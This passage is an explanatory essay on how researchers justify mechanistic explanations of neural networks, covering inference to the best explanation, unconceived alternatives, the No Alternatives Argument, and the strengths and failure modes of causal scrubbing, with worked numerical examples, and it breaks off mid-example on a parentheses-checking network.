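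Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, tries to save the inference by adding a requirement. Suppose someone finds a mess in a shared kitchen and is so angry with one flatmate that they never consider whether the other made it. That explanation was just as likely and easily available, and a calmer person would have thought of it. Davey therefore requires good reason to believe that the hypothesis is the best of all the easily available explanations, not just of those that came to mind. The researcher who tested only word counting fails this requirement, since a colleague could have suggested the phrase table in a minute.

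Besides a careful survey, Davey requires good reason to believe that the hypothesis would remain the best explanation if inquiry freely continued. Davey imagines someone who searches an unfamiliar forest for Bigfoot, by day and night and with hidden cameras, and finds nothing. Eventually "there is no Bigfoot here" becomes the best easily available explanation. But the searcher knows so little about the forest that the next discovery might change which explanation is best, for instance if some of its animals turned out to be extraordinarily good at fleeing.

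This condition is demanding, but scientists sometimes meet it. Davey borrows an example from the philosopher Deborah Mayo about Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Jean Perrin reasoned that if anything outside the liquid caused the motion, the particles would move in a coordinated pattern. They did not, which counted against every external cause, including those nobody had named.

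Most interpretability claims probably resemble the forest more than Perrin's experiment. Davey also concedes that evidence good enough to meet the second condition might support the hypothesis directly, which would make the inference to the best explanation unnecessary. If so, a researcher with such evidence would hardly need the failed shortcut.

### Unconceived alternatives

Van Fraassen pointed out that the true explanation may be missing from the list of candidates. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that in much of science it probably is. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, reconstructs the argument in three steps. First, past scientists with successful theories typically failed to conceive of serious alternatives that later scientists came to accept. Second, present scientists are probably in the same position. Third,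 nobody should therefore believe a present theory insofar as the case for it rests on eliminating its rivals.

Stanford rejected only some arguments by elimination. Magnus gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects. If the evidence clears four of them, the fifth did it. Such arguments become unreliable when nobody can list all the possible explanations, as with theories about what matter is made of or the remote history of the Earth.

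*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* states the argument in terms of probabilities. It argues that if there is probably at least one unconceived theory as plausible as the best existing one, then the catch-all hypothesis should be at least about as probable as that best theory. Eliminating rivals can then raise the best theory's probability to about one half at most. For the classifier, U would have to be at least 0.3, the probability given to the reversing head, and ruling out shortcuts could never make the head more probable than not. Finding a new rival wouldn't necessarily lower the catch-all's probability either, because the discovery is also evidence that people overlook things.

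Critics have questioned both the novelty and the reach of this argument. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, describes it as a version of underdetermination, the problem that evidence can fit several theories, combined with the familiar historical argument that present theories are probably false because past ones were successful and false. Magnus thinks the argument adds something because it explains why the old theories failed, but that it works only case by case. A theory that scientists later accept need not have been a serious rival earlier. In 1785, for example, no experiment could have shown that special relativity was wrong, but what physicists then knew would have supported Newtonian mechanics better.

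*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* raises probably the most useful objection. The historical record shows that people are bad at noticing plausible alternatives when these exist, but not that such alternatives exist in any particular case. This undermines the inference from the record to a high U, but it does not support a low U. Anyone who claims that U is low still has to provide evidence, and feeling that they have covered everything is poor evidence, because the scientists in Stanford's cases felt that too.

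Interpretability has too short a history for an induction of this kind. One network learned modular addition with Fourier transforms, a method that a researcher listing plausible algorithms beforehand could easily have left out, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens. Unlike people who study the remote past, interpretability researchers can read every weight and repeat any experiment. This makes hypotheses easier to test, but researchers still have to think of them.

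So there is no general figure for U. The paper on the cathedral problem tentatively defends letting scientists be optimistic or pessimistic when the evidence doesn't settle the question. That may be fine for private belief, but a researcher who reports that a mechanism is probably right should at least state the value of U they assumed, since a reader is equally free to choose a higher one.

### The No Alternatives Argument

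Dawid and colleagues offer the most developed argument for making U smaller. Scientists sometimes trust a theory H because they have looked hard for an alternative and found none. The argument is meant to show that this can be a good reason. It uses four variables:

- T is the proposition that H is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations.
- Y is the unknown number of alternatives to H that satisfy the theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make distinguishable predictions about future experiments.
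- F_A is the observation that the scientific community has not found any such alternative.
- D is the difficulty of the problem, which also covers how clever the scientists are and what resources they have.

The theorem needs five assumptions:

- **A1.** Once Y is known, F_A has no further bearing on T.
- **A2.** D and Y are independent.
- **A3.** P(F_A | Y = k, D = j) never rises as the number of alternatives k grows, and never falls as the difficulty j grows.
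- **A4.** P(T | Y = k) never rises as k grows.
- **A5.** There are two possible values of Y, one smaller than the other, such that T is more probable given the smaller value and, at some level of difficulty, so is F_A.

These assumptions imply that P(T | F_A) > P(T). A second theorem extends the result to people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

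Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose H has either no alternatives or five, with equal probability, and T has a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. T then starts at 0.60. The problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. With no alternatives, the search must come up empty. With five, it comes up empty with probability 0.2 if the problem is easy and 0.8 if it is hard, or 0.5 on average. An empty search therefore raises the probability of "no alternatives" from 1/2 to 2/3, and

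P(T | F_A) = (2/3 × 0.9) + (1/3 × 0.3) = 0.70

The same observation raises the probability that the problem is hard from 0.50 to 0.60. The probability of T rises by a slightly smaller proportion. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that a search that finds no alternatives may be stronger evidence about the searchers than about the theory.

The difficulty of the problem (D) and the number of alternatives (Y) also seem unlikely to be independent for neural networks. A larger network probably allows more mechanisms and is harder to search. If D and Y rise together, failing to find an alternative can be evidence that the problem is hard, and therefore that more alternatives exist.

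Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, attacks assumptions A4 and A5, which make the probability of a hypothesis depend on how many rivals it has. Dawid and colleagues reason that scientists have no perfect method for picking the true theory, so they are more likely to have picked it if there are fewer to pick from. Van Basshuysen answers that scientists don't pick theories at random, and that an empiricist who denies that failing to find rivals is evidence for H will also deny these assumptions.

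Van Basshuysen also gives a counterexample with ten hypotheses, each with a probability of 0.1. Five of them imply a background hypothesis, and the other five contradict it. Eliminating one of the first five makes the background hypothesis less probable, and van Basshuysen concludes that the four left in that group should fall to about 0.099, even though there are now fewer alternatives. This seems to count the elimination twice, because ordinary conditioning already lowers the background hypothesis to 4/9 and raises each of the nine remaining hypotheses to 1/9, or about 0.11. The general complaint still holds despite the bad example, since A4 does need an argument in each case.

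Mechanistic claims raise a further difficulty, because Dawid and colleagues count two theories as one if they make exactly the same predictions. Their conclusion is also about empirical adequacy, not truth. If the predictions concern only a network's outputs, a reversing head and a phrase table that classify every review alike count as one theory. The argument could then support a claim about the classifier's behaviour but not about its mechanism. To distinguish the two mechanisms, a researcher has to include predictions about what happens inside the network when somebody intervenes.

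Even with that repair, the theorem does not cover a failed shortcut. F_A means that a search found no alternative, whereas a failed shortcut is an alternative that somebody found but that did not fit the data. Because it did not fit, it was never one of the rivals counted in Y, and its failure is almost no evidence of how many such rivals exist.

A5 requires a search to be more likely to find nothing when there are fewer alternatives. But a researcher who tries only word counting will almost certainly find no rival to the reversing head, whether no other mechanisms fit or fifty do. In the numerical example, the 0.2 and the 0.8 both become roughly 1, and T stays at 0.60.

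### Simple defaults in ecology and animal psychology

Researchers often call a shortcut a "null hypothesis". The term comes from statistics, and it makes rejecting the shortcut sound like a standard way to establish the account they favour. Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not Null Enough*, examine two fields where scientists use the term this loosely.

Ecologists usually explain how common or rare the species in a community are by selection, meaning that species differ in how they compete for resources. Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory instead assumes that individuals of all species have the same chances, and explains the differences by random births and deaths, immigration and the appearance of new species. In another example, from comparative psychology, chimpanzees prefer to steal food that a competitor can't see. Most researchers think that chimpanzees keep track of what others see. Daniel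 Povinelli and colleagues propose instead that they follow rules about observable behaviour, such as "if there is a clear line from its eye to the food, it will defend the food".

Supporters of the neutral theory and of the behavioural rules call their hypothesis the null because it is simpler, and hold that everyone should accept it until it is refuted. Bausman and Halina mainly criticise this bias towards the simple default. An argument from a defeated shortcut has the opposite bias. Bausman and Halina compare their cases with one that Elisabeth Lloyd found in evolutionary biology, where scientists favour their own account by labelling a competing hypothesis the null, so that it looks like something good science should reject. They consider both practices unjustified for the same reasons.

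Those reasons come from the role of a null hypothesis in a real experiment. To test whether a treatment works, an experimenter assigns subjects to groups at random, so that traits such as age and education differ between the groups only by chance. The null hypothesis is that these chance differences account for the whole result. If that is very improbable, the experimenter can conclude that the treatment had some effect. The experiment's design justifies this conclusion by controlling for other possible causes, but the conclusion still doesn't explain how the treatment works.

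The behavioural rules and the neutral theory are rival explanations rather than statistical nulls. In the chimpanzee experiments, the statistical null is that random variation, for instance in the order of trials, produced the result. If it is rejected, the chimpanzees could still be either following behavioural rules or tracking what others see. The word count is likewise a rival account of what the network does, and no randomisation has ruled out every explanation except the word count and the reversing head.

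The ecological case also shows that a good fit can be weak evidence for a theory. Drew Purves and Stephen Pacala described two local communities so different that the members of one could not live in the other. The neutral theory holds within each community, but selection is strong across the two. Their combined pattern of abundance is still exactly what the neutral theory predicts, so an ecologist who fitted only that pattern would wrongly conclude that differences between species play no part.

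"Simpler" is not always a clear description, either. Bausman and Halina note that the neutral model leaves out selection but has three adjustable parameters, while an older model that includes selection has two. Similarly, a phrase table needs no reversing operation but may need thousands of entries.

### Arguing for a smaller U

A researcher can justify a smaller U by showing that the possible explanations form a bounded class, as in the manor with five suspects. This is sometimes feasible for a narrow question about a network. Suppose the classifier has eight attention heads and the question is which of them the network needs to reach 90% on the negated reviews. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of heads, and the researcher can test them all, though more than one set may pass. But the class is bounded only because the question is about location, and the 256 tests don't limit the possible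 explanations of what each head computes.

A complete list of alternatives can also mislead. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* describes how the debate over human origins once looked like a choice between a recent African origin and separate evolution in several regions. Genetic data replaced this choice with a range of theories about how much different populations interbred. "The network reverses sentiment, or it looks phrases up, or it does neither" is also a complete list, but answering yes or no to each option would not be enough to describe a network that did some of both.

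Perrin's strategy rules out a class of mechanisms without listing them all. The researcher looks for something that every mechanism in the class would have to do, and checks whether the network does it. For example, any mechanism in which a head carries information about "not" to the position of "good" requires that head to attend from "good" back to "not". If no head ever does, the researcher can rule out all such mechanisms, whatever else they would have computed.

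When nobody can bound the class of alternatives, the remaining option is to have people who want to find a rival search for one, and to record the search. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the chance of an overlooked rival depends on social and historical facts, such as how the scientific community is organised and how long the theory has been around. The paper on the cathedral problem likewise mentions vigorous attempts to generate alternatives and funding for minority views. The search should therefore involve people who would benefit from finding a rival, as the author of the favoured mechanism usually would not. The record should state who looked, for how long, what they tried and what would have counted as a rival.

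Even with such a record, the searchers may have failed because the problem was too hard for them. An organiser could estimate how likely this is by giving them other networks with deliberately built mechanisms and counting how often they find the right one. After word counting failed, the odds were three to two in favour of the reversing head over the untested alternatives. Suppose the searchers would find the correct alternative eight times in ten if there were one, and would find nothing if the head were real. Finding nothing would then raise the odds to 7.5 to one. If they would find the alternative only three times in ten, the odds would rise to just over two to one. The measured success rate will probably be too high, because the test uses only mechanisms that somebody has already thought of.

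## Causal scrubbing and the wrong hypotheses it accepts

The reversing head and the phrase table would give the film-review classifier the same verdicts, so telling them apart requires intervening inside the network. Causal scrubbing, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is a general procedure for doing this. The researcher writes down a precise hypothesis about how the network produces some behaviour. A program then replaces activations with those from other inputs, wherever the hypothesis implies this should make no difference, and measures how well the network still performs. If performance falls, at least part of the hypothesis is wrong. If performance holds up, the hypothesis may be right, but several kinds of wrong hypothesis also pass.

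### How the method works

In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a hypothesis consists of two diagrams and a link between them:

- The model's graph, G, shows the calculation that the network performs, from the input to a final number that measures the behaviour. This number is usually the loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct answers, so lower is better. The researcher may redraw the graph, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as it still gives the same result on every input.
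- The interpretation graph, I, shows the simpler calculation that the researcher thinks the network carries out. Its nodes are features that people can understand, such as "the first number is above 3".
- The correspondence, c, pairs each node of I with a node of G. Wherever I connects two nodes, G must connect their partners. Under the hypothesis, any part of G without a partner in I is unimportant.

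Causal scrubbing tests only whether inputs that share a value of a feature are interchangeable at the node matched to that feature. The correspondence between features and nodes doesn't specify what an activation looks like when its feature is true. The method can't distinguish "the first number is above 3" from "the first number is 3 or less", because both sort the inputs into the same two groups.

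In Redwood Research's toy example, each input is three numbers and a true-or-false label. In the model's graph, nodes A, B and C each read the input, node D combines their results, and a last node compares D with the label. Under the hypothesis, A represents whether the first number is above 3, B whether the second is, and D whether at least one of them is, while C and the third number don't matter.

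The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have the label True. The program can replace A's activation on the first input with A's activation on the second, since 5 and 8 are both above 3. It cannot do the same with B alone, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. But it can replace D's activation as a whole, because the OR is true for both inputs.

The full algorithm starts at the output, works back towards the input, and makes every kind of swap that the hypothesis allows in the same run. A run on (5, 6, 7) might go like this, with random draws invented for the example:

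1. The OR is true for (5, 6, 7), so the program draws another input for which it is true, (8, 0, 4). A and B now have to match this new input, not the original.
2. For A, the program draws an input whose first number is above 3, like the 8, and gets (4, 1, 9). For B, it draws one whose second number is not above 3, like the 0, and gets (2, 3, 6). For C, it draws any input at all, (1, 7, 2).
3. Only the first number matters to A, so the program keeps the 4, takes the other two numbers from a random input, and runs A on (4, 5, 0). In the same way it keeps the 3 for B and runs B on (6, 3, 8).
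4. D combines these three activations, and the last node compares the result with the original label, True.

If the hypothesis is correct, D is still true, although A, B and C all ran on other inputs. Suppose instead that A checks whether the first number is above 6. A gives false on (4, 5, 0), B also gives false, and the network gets the example wrong. The intact network gets it right, because the 6 in second place is enough. The program repeats the procedure for many inputs and compares the average loss with the intact network's.

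Redwood Research's appendix, also titled *Causal scrubbing*, proves that each input drawn in this way follows the same distribution as the dataset, so every node in the interpretation still receives a realistic mix of values. It also proves that the inputs are otherwise as random as possible. This randomness makes the test demanding, because a single run checks all the claims in the hypothesis together, but it can also make it slow, since the number of paths through the graph may grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

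### Five revisions of a hypothesis about induction

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research give the most detail in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. They studied induction heads in a small language model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Induction heads are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. For example, the model splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If a text mentions Mr. Dursley and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", an induction head helps the model predict "ley".

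An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each earlier token. It attends most to the tokens whose keys match best and copies their values. The simple hypothesis, which resembles the account in earlier research, is that a head in the first layer records at each token which token came before it, so "ley" carries a record of "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head attends to "ley" because it followed the first "urs", and copies it. If so, the induction head's queries and values depend only on the tokens themselves, and its keys depend only on the head that records the previous token.

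The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on text where induction tends to help. When the team replaced the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. They scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 increase the scrubbed model avoided. They scrubbed the inputs to the queries, keys and values separately and then all together.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
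|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple version | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average effect of the first-layer heads at the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
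| 5. Add a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The summary post reports 86% for revision 4 of the hypothesis, and the longer account reports 89% for revision 5. Revision 5 adds the rule that the previous-token head departs from its usual pattern near certain quotation marks and near a few tokens such as "a", "to" and the full stop. Adding this rule raised the score by three percentage points, even though Chan and colleagues call it "clearly somewhat wrong" because it treats these departures as the same when they differ from token to token.

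The failure of the simple version showed only that the induction heads use information which that version leaves out. This is a weak conclusion, like concluding that the film-review classifier does more than count words. The failure didn't show that the missing information was the last three tokens, or the average effect of the other heads. The evidence for those claims came from scrubbing the revised hypotheses. The separate scores did help the team see where to look, since the queries had the lowest score.

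The failure was also unsurprising. When the team described the experiment to some of the researchers behind the earlier account and asked them to guess the combined score, their guesses were roughly right. Because the result was expected, it can't change the probabilities much.

The rise from 35% to 91% also needs careful interpretation, because each of the first three revisions let more of the original text through to the induction heads and so permitted fewer swaps. Opening almost any pathway that carries useful information will raise the score. At the extreme, a hypothesis under which everything matters permits no swaps that change anything, so it recovers 100% while explaining nothing. Chan and colleagues were aware of this, and they preferred revision 4 to revision 3 despite its lower score because its claims were more definite. But they chose the revisions by looking at the scores,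 and tried several sets of token positions before settling on the last three. Scores on new text, with a hypothesis fixed in advance, would be better evidence.

Most of these hypotheses were about pathways. The interpretation graph was the model's graph with some connections deleted, and each remaining node passed on everything it received. A high score for such a hypothesis is evidence that the remaining pathways carry enough information, but it is little evidence about what the heads compute from that information.

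### Tests on graphs with known answers

Nobody knows the correct hypothesis for a trained network, so it is hard to tell whether a high score is deserved. Other researchers therefore tried causal scrubbing on small artificial graphs they had built.

One graph adds four digits from left to right. The researchers tested all 24 hypotheses about the order in which it adds them. The correct order gave a squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 when they shuffled the answers at random. Swapping the first two digits in the hypothesis did not raise the error, because 4 + 9 and 9 + 4 give the same subtotal. Other changes of order did raise it, generally by more when the hypothesis got more of the calculation wrong.

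To see why, suppose the input is 4, 9, 6, 1 and, under a wrong hypothesis, the graph adds the first and third digits before the others. The first subtotal should then depend only on 4 + 6 = 10, so the program may replace it with the first subtotal from 3, 2, 7, 5, where those digits also add up to 10. But the graph actually adds the first two digits, so its subtotal changes from 13 to 5 and the final answer is wrong. Causal scrubbing worked on this task as its designers intended.

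### Equivalent algorithms

Another of the artificial graphs takes two digits from 1 to 9, calculates one divided by each, and checks whether the first result is smaller than the second. The researchers tested the hypothesis that the graph checks whether the first digit is larger. These are different calculations with the same answer, and the hypothesis passed with an error of 0, compared with 0.49 for random labels.

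The hypothesis wasn't exactly false, since its single node, "the first digit is larger", corresponds to a whole section of the graph that does compute whether the first digit is larger. But passing the test isn't evidence that the graph compares the digits directly. The difference can matter outside the test data. With 2 and −1, the first number is larger, but its reciprocal (1/2) is not smaller than the second number's reciprocal (−1), so the two methods disagree.

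The same problem arises with procedures for sorting a list. If the interpretation has one node for "the sorted list", causal scrubbing can't show which sorting procedure the network uses. If it has a node for each intermediate step, and the network uses a different procedure, scrubbing will usually change something the output depends on. So the method can distinguish two algorithms with the same outputs if the hypothesis specifies intermediate values on which they differ.

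The film-review classifier illustrates how much detail a hypothesis needs. Suppose the hypothesis is only that, after the head has acted, the activation at a sentiment word represents the sentiment of the whole phrase. The program can then swap the activation for "not good" with the one for "never fine", since both phrases are negative. A network with a head that reverses sentiment and a network that looks up phrases in a table would both pass.

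A finer hypothesis is that the head's output represents only whether there is a negation, while another node represents the word's own sentiment. Under this hypothesis, the program may combine "good" with the head's output from "never dull". A head that reverses sentiment would still flip "good". A network whose table contains "not good" and "never dull", but not "never good", would have no entry for this combination and would probably fail. If the table contained every combination in the test data, the network would pass, and the researcher would need to test phrases outside the table.

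### Errors that cancel

The artificial graphs also revealed wrong hypotheses that pass even though they predict different outputs. In the simplest case, the input is two bits, and the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 (XOR). The graph instead returns the first bit, while the hypothesis is that it returns the second.

| Input | Correct answer | Graph's answer | Answer under the hypothesis |
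|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The intact graph is right on 00 and 10 and wrong on 01 and 11, an error rate of 0.5. The hypothesis lets the program replace any input with another that has the same second bit, which makes the first bit random. The graph is then right half the time on every input. This is worse on 00 and 10 and better on 01 and 11, so the average error is still 0.5.

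The researchers describe this as recovering 100% of the loss, which is a little generous. The loss-recovered scale compares a model with one whose labels have been shuffled, and shuffling also gives an error of 0.5 here, so the calculation would involve dividing zero by zero. The example shows only that a wrong hypothesis can leave the average error unchanged.

Their other example doesn't have this problem. The input is a list of digits followed by either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the sum of the list. The graph computes the sum and then adds 2 by mistake, so its error is always 2. The hypothesis leaves out the last number, and so the program may replace it at random:

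- Half the time the replacement equals the original, and the error stays at 2.
- A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1. For the list 4, 9, 6, 1, the correct answer is 20 and the graph now returns 20, so the error is 0.
- A quarter of the time 1 replaces −1. For 4, 9, 6, −1, the correct answer is 18 and the graph returns 22, so the error is 4.

The average error is (½ × 2) + (¼ × 0) + (¼ × 4) = 2, as before. Random labels give an error of 6, so this time the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, even though it ignores a number that the graph always uses. The result depends on how the researchers measure error. With squared errors, the average would have risen from 4 to 6, and the hypothesis would have failed.

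Cancellation can happen only if the network makes mistakes, because a swap can't lower the loss on an input where it is already zero. The film-review classifier is wrong on 10% of the negated reviews. If its accuracy on these reviews stayed at 90% after scrubbing, the swaps could still have corrected all of its errors and introduced an equal number of new ones. Up to 20% of its predictions could therefore have changed without affecting its accuracy.

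### Limits that the authors found

When Redwood Research introduced the method, it described other ways a wrong hypothesis can pass, the most obvious being correlation. If two features always occur together in the dataset, they sort the inputs into the same groups and permit the same swaps. For example, if "not" were the only negation in the test reviews, the method couldn't distinguish a head that responds to negation from one that responds only to that word. If the features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, the score may fall too little for the researcher to notice. The team had this problem with a subtly wrong feature in its other study, which examined a network that checks whether parentheses balance.

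Causal scrubbing can also accept a hypothesis that leaves out components whose effects cancel. Chan and colleagues imagine an induction head that adds 10 to the score a model gives the right token, an inhibitory head that subtracts 3, and other components that add 3. The total is 10. A hypothesis that mentions only the induction head also predicts 10, so it appears complete even though it omits the other two influences. Chan and colleagues don't expect effects to cancel this exactly very often, but they warn that it could happen if a researcher keeps adding helpful components to a hypothesis until the score looks right, which is a natural way to use the method.

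Less obviously, scrubbing may make a network perform better than it should by reducing the noise in its output. Suppose the output contains a random error that is the sum of two identical parts. If the hypothesis lets the program draw these parts from different inputs, they will often partly cancel, which halves the variance of the total error. In the parentheses study, drawing parts of an activation separately raised a score from 77% to 84%, and the team concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

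The most extreme example is a hypothesis that covertly includes the right answers. A network is asked for the value of a bit that it cannot work out. On easy questions, a correct guess scores 2 and a wrong one scores −1, so it guesses. On hard questions, a correct guess would score 10 and a wrong one −20, so it answers "I don't know" and scores 0. Easy and hard questions are equally common, and its average score is 0.25.

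The false hypothesis is that the network gives its usual guess on easy questions and the correct answer on hard ones. For a hard question whose answer is 1, the program may therefore substitute any input for which the hypothesis gives 1. Half the time this is another hard question, and the network answers "I don't know". The other half of the time it is an easy question on which the network guesses 1. That is the correct answer to the original hard question, so it scores 10. Hard questions now score 5 on average, while easy ones drop from 0.5 to 0.25 because half of them turn into "I don't know". If the guesses are evenly split between 0 and 1, the overall average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6.

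A jump like that would make any researcher suspicious, since a correct hypothesis should leave the score unchanged. But a smaller gain could offset the drop caused by something the hypothesis leaves out, and the total would look normal.

### Making the test harder to pass

The easiest remedy is to compare the network's loss on each input before and after scrubbing, averaging only over repeated draws for that input. This reveals the cancellation in both examples. In the XOR example, scrubbing changes the error rate on each input from 0 or 1 to 0.5. In the sum example, it lowers the error from 2 to 1 on lists that end in 1 and raises it from 2 to 3 on lists that end in −1.

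Chan and colleagues used the overall average because some of what a network does is noise, and a researcher who had to match every output would have to explain the noise too. Even a network with random weights, which does nothing interesting, would need a detailed explanation. A critic replied that a component that has no net effect on the test data may have a large effect on other inputs. For instance, a leftover table of memorised examples might look like harmless noise in the test and then cause errors on new inputs. The critic seems right if the researcher wants to know the mechanism, but the average is more defensible if the question is only why the network does well on that dataset.

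An incomplete hypothesis can still pass a check on every individual input. If the contributions are +10, −3 and +3 on every input, a hypothesis that mentions only the +10 gets every input right. In the discussion below *Causal scrubbing*, a commenter describes a network that adds a quantity twice and subtracts it once. A hypothesis with a single copy of the quantity matches the output perfectly but describes only one of the three terms.

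Researchers can also make the hypothesis more specific, for example by replacing a node for the sentiment of a phrase with separate nodes for the negation and the word. This usually gives the program more swaps to make and rules out more equivalent algorithms. But researchers have no agreed way to measure how specific a hypothesis is, so they can't easily tell whether 86% for a detailed hypothesis is better than 91% for a vague one. More detail can even raise the score for bad reasons, as it did in the parentheses study.

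The most ambitious proposal is to let an adversary refine the hypothesis by offering a second one. The program then makes only the swaps that both hypotheses permit. If this changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important.

In the XOR example, the adversary has to choose its addition carefully. If it adds that the first bit matters too, which is correct, the program can no longer change anything and the error stays at 0.5. The adversary does better to protect the first bit only when the second bit is 1. The inputs 01 and 11 are then always wrong, 00 and 10 are still wrong half the time, and the average error rises to 0.75. If it protects the first bit only when the second is 0, the error falls to 0.25. Either change shows that the original hypothesis was missing something.

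For the induction head, the adversary would add the inhibitory head to the hypothesis, and the predicted total would fall from 10 to 7. But Chan and colleagues say the scheme is incomplete, because the adversary may need to redraw the model's graph in a form incompatible with the original hypothesis, and nobody had found a general way to combine the two. They also suspect that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation. They regard an interpretation as an argument that a later argument can overturn, unlike a computer-checked mathematical proof. An adversary makes the search for rival explanations more systematic, but it can still miss some, as human searchers can.

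### How researchers use it now

In recent work, researchers cite causal scrubbing as a standard more often than they carry it out in full. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), for example, describes it as a stricter test than ordinary patching. Its most widespread legacy may be the practice of replacing an activation with one from a random input. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), causal scrubbing made this a common alternative to replacing the activation with an average. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, suggested in the discussion of Redwood Research's post that people avoid the full method partly because it makes their explanations look bad.

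Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers in which most weights are zero, so that the circuits would be simple enough to read. They checked the circuits mainly by replacing everything outside a circuit with average values. They also adopted a requirement from the work on causal scrubbing, that a researcher who shows that a neuron is active when some concept is present must also explain why it is strongly active on one input and weakly active on another, or claim that the difference doesn't matter. They tested whether such differences matter by forcing each node to take only two values. The circuits often still worked, although the results were noisy and some nodes clearly needed more than two values. For example, a node in a circuit for nested lists took three meaningful values, for positions outside a list,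 inside one list, and inside a list within a list.

Some researchers use the term "causal scrubbing" more loosely. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) studies networks that decode speech from brain activity when a person speaks aloud, mimes or imagines speaking. It uses the term for an experiment in which the researchers copied one small region of activations from one kind of speech to another and filled the rest from a random example. This can show that the region carries enough information for the decoder, but it doesn't test any account of what the region computes, because there is no interpretation graph.

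Redwood Research also hoped that an automatic test could be used to check explanations produced by AI systems. Such systems now exist, but they don't necessarily use causal scrubbing. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) asks AI agents to propose what a component does and then design an experiment to check it. The instructions suggest interventions such as patching and replacing activations with averages. An agent can satisfy these instructions with one well-chosen experiment, whereas causal scrubbing would require it to state and test its whole hypothesis.

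### What a fail and a pass establish

A failed test is good evidence that the hypothesis, as written, is false or incomplete, but it doesn't identify the mistake. The test combines many claims, so one bad claim about the queries can make an otherwise nearly correct hypothesis fail. Several moderate errors can also combine to produce a very poor score. In the induction study, the combined score in every row of the table is within about two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the simple version, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the actual score is 0.35.

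Causal scrubbing swaps activations only between inputs that have exactly equal values of a feature. This causes problems if a network tracks a continuous quantity, such as how favourable a review is. Sorting reviews into two groups will probably lower the score, even if the hypothesis is basically right. If the researcher uses exact values instead, there may be no other input with the same value. The program can then only replace the input with itself, and the hypothesis passes without being tested.

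If the hypothesis that fails is a rival to the favoured mechanism, it counts as another failed shortcut. Its failure makes the favoured mechanism more plausible, but also the alternatives that haven't been tested.

A pass can also count directly against the untested alternatives, because it lowers the probability of every account, named or not, on which the swaps would have destroyed something the network needs. How many accounts this covers depends on the hypothesis. For the film-review classifier, suppose that word counting has been ruled out, leaving the reversing head with a probability of 0.60, the phrase table with 0.24 and the unnamed alternatives with 0.16. Suppose also that a reversing head would pass with probability 0.9 and the unnamed alternatives with probability 0.1.

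If the researcher scrubs only the vague hypothesis about the phrase's sentiment, the phrase table is as likely to pass as the head. A pass raises the probability of the head from 0.60 to 0.70, but the odds of the head against the table stay at 2.5 to 1. If the researcher scrubs the hypothesis with separate nodes for the negation and the word, the table might have only a 0.2 probability of passing. A pass then raises the probability of the head to 0.89 and its odds against the table to about 11 to 1.

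## What a positive residual measures

Testing a shortcut or a scrubbed hypothesis produces two scores, one for the intact network and one for the comparison. Researchers often subtract one from the other and credit the difference to the mechanism they favour. That difference is the positive residual. If E is the size of the effect and C is the part of it that a shortcut or other control reproduces, then

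R = E − C

The film-review classifier gets 90% of the negated reviews right and the word count gets 55%, so R is 35 percentage points.

R could be 35 points even if the network had no reversing head, because R covers everything the network does that the word count doesn't. That could include a reversing head, a phrase table, better word scores, or the extra weight that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's network gave to words near the beginning and end of a review.

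To divide up the residual, the researcher needs a third measurement. Let H be the score of a word count with a reversal rule added. Then

R = (H − C) + (E − H)

If H were 70%, the reversal rule would add 15 points and the other 20 would need another explanation. The 15 points are what such a rule could contribute, and we can't conclude from them that the network contains one. They could also understate the head's role, since the network may rely on the head even for reviews that the word count gets right.

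### A network that checks parentheses

Redwood Research's study of parentheses gives enough numbers for a worked example. The network is a transformer with three layers, each with two attention heads that can attend in both directions. It reads a sequence of up to 40 parentheses and estimates the probability that the sequence is balanced, meaning that every opening parenthesis has its own later closing one. It is right on 99.99% of the random sequences used in the tests, 26% of which are balanced.

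The team thought that the network works from right to left, tracking what proportion of the parentheses so far are opening ones, and applies two tests:

- **Count test:** over the whole sequence, the proportion is exactly one half.
- **Horizon test:** the proportion never rises above one half along the way. If it does, some opening parenthesis is never closed.

The sequence ")(" passes the count test and fails the horizon test, while "())" does the opposite. A balanced sequence passes both.

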